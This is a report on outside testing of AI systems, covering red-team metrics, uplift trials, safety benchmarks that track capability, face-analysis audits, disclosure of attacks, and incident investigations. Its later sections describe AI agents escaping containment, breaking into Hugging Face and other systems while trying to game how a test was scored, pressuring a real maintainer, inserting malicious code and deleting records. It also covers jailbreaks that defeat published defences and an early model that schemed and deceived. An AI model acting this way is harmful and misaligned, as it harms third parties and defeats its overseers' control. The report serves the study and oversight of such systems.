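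The comparison is stronger evidence about the companies. People harmed by what a model wrote make up the largest group of recorded cases, but they have almost nowhere to send a report. Companies can also be slow to accept reports of problems that researchers have studied for years. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor clearly said it wanted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

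### Who evaluates social impacts

Many researchers outside security study bias and similar harms. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They scored the reports on seven subjects, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. They also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models.

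Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. Part of the difference probably comes from how the team found its sources. It searched for outside papers by subject, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it evaluated bias, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every subject it left out. But several of the largest developers did score close to zero on some subjects:

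| Average detail in release reports (0–3) | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bias and stereotypes | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Environmental costs | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Privacy | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Financial costs | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
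| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

Outsiders can make up for some of these omissions. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot for stereotypes, but only the developer knows how much electricity a training run used or what it paid the people who labelled the data. Almost no outside studies examined labelling and moderation work. Outsiders also concentrated on popular American models, followed by Chinese ones, so a model that serves a smaller country may get very little scrutiny from anyone.

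Reporting on some subjects has become worse. Reporting on environmental costs scored an average of 2.0 for five models released in the second quarter of 2022, and 0.18 for eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Scores for reporting on bias also fell, though they partly recovered in the third quarter of 2025. One interviewee from a company said that in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator.

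Reuel and colleagues measured how fully people described their evaluations but did not judge the quality of those evaluations. A paper that reported BBQ results and explained every step could score 3. They also left out joint work with developers by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, because it covered subjects such as biological weapons. The study therefore shows that outsiders do a good deal of work on everyday harms, but not how that compares with the amount of work on catastrophes.

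### Everyday harms and catastrophes

Kalkar and colleagues think lawmakers are getting this balance wrong in their plans for independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government would license to check AI systems. They argue that laws and bills on IVOs are mostly designed for checking the largest developers' models for catastrophic harms. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of disaster, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Under that bill, the government would probably not act if a benefits system wrongly cut off 20,000 families for a month.

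They argue mainly that if the law creates demand for one kind of test, evaluators will hire and train people for that kind. The field could become "highly capable of answering developers' questions" but unable to advise a hospital on whether to buy a scheduling tool. Testing the model alone wouldn't settle the hospital's question, because the risk depends on how the model is used. The same model might draft emails or screen job applicants, and perhaps only the second use needs an independent check.

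The embedded projects at OpenAI fit this description fairly well, since none is mainly about discrimination or bad advice. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace part of the problem to red teaming's origins in war games and computer security. Testers learned to imagine an enemy, so they may overlook harms that occur without one, such as a model's bias against people who write in a dialect.

It also matters who gets to define harm. Adan and colleagues studied twelve evaluation projects concerned with Africa. African researchers often supplied data, languages and test questions, while institutions elsewhere kept control of the computing and the evaluation framework, including what counts as harm and how to score it. A Kenyan researcher, for example, might add a question about mobile-money fraud to someone else's test but have no power to make fraud a priority.

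This doesn't prove that researchers in general neglect everyday harms. Kalkar and colleagues criticise the design of IVOs, and the mapping of social-impact research found hundreds of outside evaluations on the subjects that concern them. The complaint is more convincing when applied to access and legal backing, which have gone largely to people who study catastrophes.

One good objection to setting research priorities by counting incidents is that the counts depend on press coverage. The AI Incident Database relies on media reports and public submissions, and Piao and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the share of misinformation, which is meant to attract attention. Security flaws may be undercounted, because a company may fix one quietly or never notice that someone used it. However, the same bias can hide everyday harm. A job applicant with a gap in her work history will probably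 never learn that a model rejected her, so no journalist will write about it.

Counts also ignore severity, since an offensive joke and a death are each one incident. And a list of past incidents can't contain a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Suppose one flaw costs 10,000 people $500 each every year, or $5 million in total. Another has never hurt anyone, but has some yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage:

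| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected damage per year |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million |

The disaster deserves more attention than the everyday flaw at the first of these probabilities and less at the last. At every one of them, though, an incident database would contain thousands of entries for the everyday flaw and none for the disaster, so the reply is right that incident counts can't settle which deserves more attention. But it doesn't show that catastrophes deserve most of the effort, because an estimate of one in 1,000 can't come from the database either. Expected damage also isn't the only consideration. An extra researcher may achieve more on a problem that few people have studied, or on one that a company could fix next week.

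The counts do show that people are suffering these harms now and that most vendors don't ask for reports of them. The reply doesn't justify failing to ask, because a form for reporting discriminatory answers would take some staff time but wouldn't stop anyone from studying biological weapons.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule) and finds that 79% score safety only as pass or fail, ignoring how bad a failure would be. It recommends multiplying likelihood by severity, as safety engineers in other industries do.

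### What counts as a successful attack

Red teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. This rate depends on which answers are judged harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none at all. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or let the grading software decide what was harmful.

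The choice of grading software can change which model looks weaker. The team attacked two older Meta models with 520 harmful requests each and ran eight automatic graders on the same answers. One researcher also labelled every answer by hand. The table shows the hand labels and the results from the two graders that disagreed most about which model was weaker.

| Who judged the answers | Successful attacks on Llama 2 | Successful attacks on Llama 3 |
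|---|---:|---:|
| Researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A paper could report that Llama 3 was the safer model if it used the HarmBench classifier, but the less safe one if it used OpenAI Moderation. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 answers to requests for things like fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 32 answers in which Llama 3 had apparently refused to help, mostly because the refusals mentioned bombs or weapons.

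Better software wouldn't remove every disagreement between graders. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence and two others treated it as a parody. Both views are defensible, depending on whether harm means doing what the user asked or producing something that could hurt somebody. Wan and colleagues want researchers to state which definition they use and to check their grader against a small hand-labelled sample.

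The study used one person's labels as its reference, and these models are well behind current ones. A second attack worked on most requests, and all eight graders ranked it far above the first. A success rate can therefore still reveal a large difference between attacks, but it is a poor guide to small ones.

Comparing rates from different papers is even riskier. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons are between rates that measure different things. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak has an independent 2% chance of working. A team that tries it once per request will report a success rate of about 2%, while a team that tries it 50 times per request and counts any success will report about 64%. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who saw only the rates would think the second team had tested a far more dangerous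 model.

### How much a model adds

Even a perfectly graded attack shows only that the model produced harmful text. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-team exercises usually end there. The testers don't ask whether anyone could use the text, or could have found the same thing with a search engine. The proposed alternative is to measure uplift, the amount by which a model increases a person's ability to do harm:

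**uplift = people's performance with the AI ÷ people's performance without it**

An uplift of 1 means the model made no difference. For a fair comparison, the people without the AI should still have the internet and other ordinary tools.

In a hypothetical trial, researchers worry that a model could help novices make a dangerous substance. They can't ethically test that directly, so they recruit 300 novices for a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. All the novices can use a search engine and textbooks. A third also get model A, and another third get model B. The researchers already know how often each model answers harmful requests from red teamers.

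| Group | Harmful requests the model answers | Novices who finish the task | Uplift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No model | – | 10 of 100 | – |
| Model A | 20% | 30 of 100 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 80% | 11 of 100 | 1.1 |

Model B's attack success rate is four times model A's, but nearly all the information in its answers is in textbooks. Model A seldom answers harmful requests, but when it does, its answers are very useful to an attacker. A developer with time to fix only one of them should start with model A, even though attack success rate makes model B look more dangerous.

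Vaccaro and colleagues would also run each model on the task alone. If model A finished the task 29% of the time without human help, the novices were mostly relaying its work, and a policy that relied on novices being clumsy would give little protection.

The uplift ratio is 5 whether the success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%, although the second rise adds a hundred times as many successful people. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. That is sensible if the task really is impossible without help. But by the 3/*n* rule, when none of 100 people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. If six of 100 then succeed with the model, the real uplift could be enormous or only about 2. Researchers should report the two success rates as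 well as the ratio.

These trials are also hard to do well, because a harmless task may be a poor substitute for the dangerous one. A large trial can take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends. Published trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have had problems such as small samples and missing control groups. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying uplift, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm.

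Uplift measures misuse, so it doesn't apply directly to the job applicant or to a patient who is told by a chatbot to take a dangerous dose. But it still matters what would have happened without the AI. A screening tool that rejects qualified women is harmful, but an employer deciding whether to withdraw it should also know how often its human recruiters did the same. Few benchmarks include such a comparison.

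Vaccaro and colleagues suggest saving time by using benchmark scores to predict a new model's uplift, and running a human trial only as a spot check or when the prediction looks alarming. This would work only if the benchmarks measured something related to the danger.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

Researchers already had reason in 2024 to doubt what safety benchmarks measured. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared chat models' safety scores with their general ability. For each of 26 models, they combined the results of twelve ordinary tests, including mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were identical, and −100% would mean they were opposite. They counted anything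 below 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite a trick | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
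| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, get higher scores on these tests, and advertise the result as progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice.

A benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off. But that improvement would have come anyway, so a researcher who claims to have made a model safer has to show a gain beyond what extra capability would bring. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have one too. The negative correlations are the most worrying, because they suggest that some problems get worse as models become more capable.

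The models in that study are now old, but later work has found similar patterns. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are true) separately from honesty (whether it still states those beliefs under pressure). Accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training, but larger models still lied when pressed. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

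Bias testing has changed little. Ren and colleagues warned in 2024 that one version of the bias benchmark BBQ mostly measured capability, and that developers, including Google DeepMind, were reporting it as a safety result. Two years later, BBQ accuracy was still often the only bias score in a commercial release.

Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and also found that safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often disagree and can rank the models quite differently. This could mean that some of the tests are bad, or that "bias" covers several different things. The rankings also depended a good deal on the form of the test. Benchmarks that used an AI model to grade free-form answers tended to produce similar rankings whatever they were supposed to measure.

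A single overall safety score would be misleading. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks and finds three separate underlying abilities. One is how strictly a model refuses requests. Models that did well on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model refuses harmless ones. A developer could raise its model's HarmBench score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including a nurse's legitimate question about a dose.

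Tests of AI agents have some of the same faults. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated what a program would score if it ignored the records and always answered "unsafe". R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" answers that are correct with the share of unsafe records caught. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so the program would be right about that share of its answers and catch every unsafe record. Its F1 would be 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

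Wang and colleagues also found that three agent benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but it recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless, the lowest share of any model. Tests that measure different behaviour can reasonably disagree, but this becomes a problem when a customer choosing a model treats one result as a measure of the agent's overall safety.

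*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks, 34 of which use a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes can't hurt anyone. On several of the benchmarks, some agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. Such an agent could do very well on a test that measured only whether it recognised danger.

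## When findings reduce harm and when testing causes it

Even a test that measures the right harm reduces it only if the developer accepts the finding, can repair the flaw, and does so before others exploit it, and if the repair holds. Suppose a developer accepts 90% of sound findings, can repair 80% of the flaws they identify, and repairs 70% of those flaws in time, but only 40% of the repairs hold. About 20% of the sound findings then lead to lasting protection. Accepting every sound finding would raise that figure only to 22%, while doubling the share of repairs that hold would raise it to 40%.

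These percentages are invented, because nobody has tracked a large set of AI flaws from discovery to outcome. Even counting how many findings were accepted is hard, since the Belfer Center found no specific public response to most of the serious outside findings it collected.

The best evidence on timing comes from ordinary software. Bilge and Dumitraş (*Before We Knew It*, 2012) used data from 11 million computers to study security holes that attackers had found before the public did. Attackers had used the typical hole for 312 days before it was disclosed, and the number of attacks then rose as much as 100,000-fold. A slow repair is therefore bad at any time and much worse once the flaw is public. There seems to be no comparable data for AI.

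Researchers know more about whether repairs hold, and the results are poor. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes tests of 22 models in which 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Only about 3% of attempts succeeded, but testers got past the safeguards of every model.

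### The face-analysis audits

The clearest early measurement of what an outside finding achieves concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The products misclassified very few lighter-skinned men but a great many darker-skinned women.

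Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions within seven months of it.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
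| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The named companies' error rates for this group fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and they ended up well ahead of Amazon and Kairos overall. People often cite this as proof that naming companies works. It probably did work here, but the study can't show that Amazon and Kairos improved less, because it has no earlier figures for them and their error rates may have started at 50%.

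Some of the improvement may have other causes. The named companies may already have been working on new versions, and face analysis was improving generally, although Amazon's and Kairos's results suggest that general progress hadn't solved the problem for everyone. The companies also knew that the auditors used official portraits of politicians, and could have tuned their products to such photographs. IBM tested its new version on similar photographs and announced an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. The two tests used different photographs and may have treated doubtful answers differently, but a customer who had only IBM's figure would have been far too confident in its product.

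Later audits found similar problems in related products. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms that match faces to identities. Many of them wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the people were Asian or African American as when they were white. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had fixed the problems that the first auditors measured, but Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, found that the companies' face detection products still made more errors on degraded photographs of people with darker skin.

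None of these studies measured harm directly. A wrongful arrest involving facial recognition usually begins with a mistaken face match, so more accurate gender classification wouldn't have prevented it. A more accurate product may also sell better to people who want to watch crowds.

### What recent outside tests have changed

Some of the most specific recent examples come from government institutes. In 2025 CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports about its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI said some led to engineering changes and others to stricter policy enforcement.

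Anthropic gave a similar account that year of its work with the two institutes. It wrote that one class of finding had led it to restructure its safeguards. This is more promising than blocking the particular prompts that testers sent, because an attacker can reword a prompt in a minute.

The public mostly has to rely on the companies' word that findings led to fixes. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* states that the institutes' work "led to concrete improvements in our systems", but doesn't list them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out. Their source is the annual report of UK AISI's parent ministry, and the figure doesn't show how many were repaired. It would help a good deal if the institutes published how many flaws they had retested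 and how many of the original attacks still worked.

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. Unusually, Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card. It then released a later version in which it said it had largely fixed the problem, but the evidence for the fix came from Anthropic's own tests, not Apollo's. Anthropic might also have dropped the early version without Apollo's advice, since developers rarely release their first attempt.

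Outside comments sometimes change a test without changing the model. For example, assessors persuaded OpenAI to revise how it estimated the worst harm someone could do with gpt-oss. Clear cases of an outsider stopping a launch are harder to find, and when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it acted on its own results.

### Whether to publish an attack

A researcher who has found a way past a model's safeguards can tell only the developer, publish the general result, or publish everything someone would need to repeat it. One argument for publishing is that it presses the developer to fix the flaw. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosing a software flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Publication also lets other developers check their own models and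 lets customers decide whether to keep using a product.

The argument against publishing a flaw is that attackers can learn about it too. Suppose that 5 people a week would misuse an unpublished flaw and 50 a week would misuse a published one. If publication gets the developer to repair the flaw in 4 weeks, there will be 200 cases of misuse. If the researcher keeps the flaw secret, there will be only 100 cases if the developer repairs it in 20 weeks, but 260 if the developer ignores it for a year. In this example, she should publish only if she expects the developer to take more than 40 weeks to repair the flaw if it is kept secret.

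The case for publication is weaker for AI in one respect. A developer may be unable to fix the flaw completely, so the 50 cases a week could continue long after the paper comes out. An attack on one company's model may also work on others, including open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and nobody can send a fix to all those copies. Coordinated disclosure gives a developer time, but a deadline does little for people using a model that nobody maintains.

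Secrecy can also cause harm, because developers and customers may trust a defence that doesn't work. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences whose makers had tested them and reported excellent results. Without a published attack, a company might have installed one of them and assumed it worked.

That study taught readers something general about how to test defences, but many attack papers teach less. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), the AI security researcher Javier Rando complained that the field was turning into a competition for higher success rates, with little gain in understanding. Developers already know that determined people can get past their safeguards, so another demonstration gives them one more jailbreak to block while also giving attackers one more to try.

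A paper that explains why a whole class of defences fails remains useful after the developer has blocked every example in it. Researchers sometimes can't tell in advance whether they are writing such a paper, and even a dull attack can matter if it works on a product that the company has called safe. They can usually explain the failure by describing the weakness, naming the models and reporting the success rates, and share the working prompts only with developers and with researchers who need to check the result. Withholding the prompts makes the work harder to reproduce, which is a real loss, but it seems worth accepting for a flaw that could help someone build a weapon.

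### The break-in at Hugging Face

Testing can also harm people before anyone has a finding to publish. An OpenAI evaluation of its models' hacking ability led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was mainly using an unreleased research model and had switched off many of the safeguards its customers get. Hugging Face bore much of the risk without knowing that a test was under way. So did a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another service, whose systems the AI agents also entered, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

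Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it still didn't know whose model was responsible. It had found that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials but didn't tamper with its public models. Its staff had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and ask users to consider changing their access tokens. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and publicly admitted its role the next day.

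Hugging Face's staff had also tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack on the company. The models' safety filters, which a red teamer would count as an improvement, blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with open weights, on their own computers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that in late May an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On July 5 the security team opened an incident, closed some of the routes the agents had used, and later let the tests resume. The people leading that response didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. By July 8 agents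 were back on the internet. Someone inside the company had the finding weeks before the break-in, but it didn't reach the people who could have acted on it.

OpenAI investigated the attack with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated it separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents were communicating, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the exercise was scored so that they could cheat.

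The exercise itself contributed to the problem, because an agent with an impossible task and a large budget has plenty of time to try other things. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercise's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 were impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and agreed on seven questions with them. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. An outsider has therefore checked much of what the agents did, but the account of the fixes is OpenAI's own. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation after imposing very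 restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that plane crash investigators get.

The terms improved during the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule. Redwood Research, which also published the report, explains that the investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders. The agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board, but many transcripts were incomplete, so the investigators estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the activity. AI agents running as copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't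 rule out that it had misled them.

METR stands by its conclusions, but it also disclosed that it had worried its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This worry affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. Evaluators seldom put such concerns in writing.

OpenAI says that it has isolated its test systems more thoroughly, delayed some large training runs and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have produced an alert more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weak evidence that the monitoring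 would detect a different one. California has since sued the company over the attack.

### Outside testers can cause harm too

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's admission, UK AISI discovered that its own test had gone wrong. Its *Incident Report* says that AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In ten runs, agents took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Claude Mythos 5, which was run 43 times. The tenth involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

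In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. Nobody had asked him or anyone else connected with the project to take part in a safety test. UK AISI found no lasting harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result. Its staff stopped every run within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier.

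UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October 1 it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them, and it was resuming most of its work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI had also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. UK AISI and Anthropic each analysed the model's conduct, and UK AISI said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review.

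The institute's defence is that its job is to discover such behaviour before the public meets it. This has some merit, since Anthropic's own pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later reproduced much of it in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. UK AISI could apparently have learned much of this without exposing a stranger to the behaviour. Simulated testing should come first, even though the institute may not have known what to look for until the real incident and a model may behave differently in a simulation.

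Anthropic's Claude models entered outside organisations' systems in four incidents during exercises that an evaluation partner had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In one incident, 15 outside systems installed malicious software that Mythos 5 had published. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 copied user data from a real company and deleted records. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

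Inviting METR, an outside investigator, helped Anthropic find another incident before METR had started work. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. While gathering material for METR in August, it found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models were too ready to believe this when the evidence pointed the other way.

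Anthropic has added tests for this behaviour, and the results show that a fix can be only partial. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that they thought the environment was simulated. They may be less dangerous than the 30% rate suggests, or they may have become better at finding an excuse. METR has an eight-week agreement to investigate, with access to staff and to transcripts beyond those of the incidents.

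### Whether evaluations help developers build stronger models

Evaluators may also speed up the progress they are trying to monitor. A good test of a dangerous ability shows a developer what its model can't yet do. If a program can score the answers, the developer can also train the model on similar tasks, rewarding it when it succeeds.

SWE-bench Verified shows how a safety test can become a target. OpenAI released this set of 500 real programming problems in August 2024, partly to track whether models were becoming able to work autonomously, which it treated as a risk. GPT-4o solved 33% of the problems. Companies were soon advertising their scores, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported 81% for Claude Opus 4.5.

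This doesn't prove that the test made models better at programming. Developers would have worked on programming anyway because customers pay for it, and nobody can observe how fast they would have progressed without this benchmark. Some gains on a popular test may also not be gains in ability. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new questions to match a well-known public set, and some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%. The most advanced models showed little sign of this. Singh and colleagues' experiment with Chatbot Arena data is more direct evidence that a developer can train towards a particular test, but it concerned questions like those on the test, so it is weak evidence about general ability.

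Evaluators can keep their tasks private, as METR does with most of its own, and give developers a score without showing them the failed answers. This secrecy makes it harder for developers to optimize for the test, but it also stops other researchers from checking whether the tasks are sound. That check matters because impossible tasks were part of what went wrong at OpenAI.

The risk that a test will speed developers up probably varies a great deal with what it measures. Few companies want to sell a model that is better at making pathogens, so a test of that ability gives them little to aim for. Tests of programming, hacking and AI research measure abilities that developers already want their models to have, and much of the research on how people could lose control of AI depends on those tests.

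## Laws and agreements that assign the testing

No American law yet requires AI developers to let outsiders check how they test their models. Illinois will require this from January 2028, and several other governments have begun to decide who may do the checking. Nearly all of the new rules still let developers choose who checks them.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and a 2025 code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

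Signatories promise to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody.

The exception for a failed search is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the developer decides who is qualified and might reject every candidate. It must explain the lack of an evaluator to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A company that breaks the Act itself risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

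### The Illinois audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that California and New York already had similar laws on how large developers manage and report catastrophic risks, but that neither requires an independent audit. New York's legislature had passed such a requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

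Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

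The auditor checks whether the company has complied with section 10, and doesn't have to test any model. Section 10 mainly requires the company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the dangers of using a model inside the company. But the company sets its own thresholds, so a developer that promised little would pass if it did what it promised.

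Such an audit could still be useful. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, an auditor with the logs could have checked whether OpenAI had a written rule for alerts like the one its staff received in June, and whether anyone followed it. But OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in to the state. Nobody died, and nobody has suggested the damage came near $1 billion, so the break-in would count as a "critical safety incident" only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

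The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but the company can require her to read it on site and can limit her notes. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get a redacted copy, so the audit provisions give no one outside the company a right to read the full report. The company describes and justifies its own redactions, whereas METR could tell readers itself when its findings about Anthropic depended on evidence they couldn't see.

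A bad report brings no automatic penalty, but the attorney general can sue a company that has broken its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

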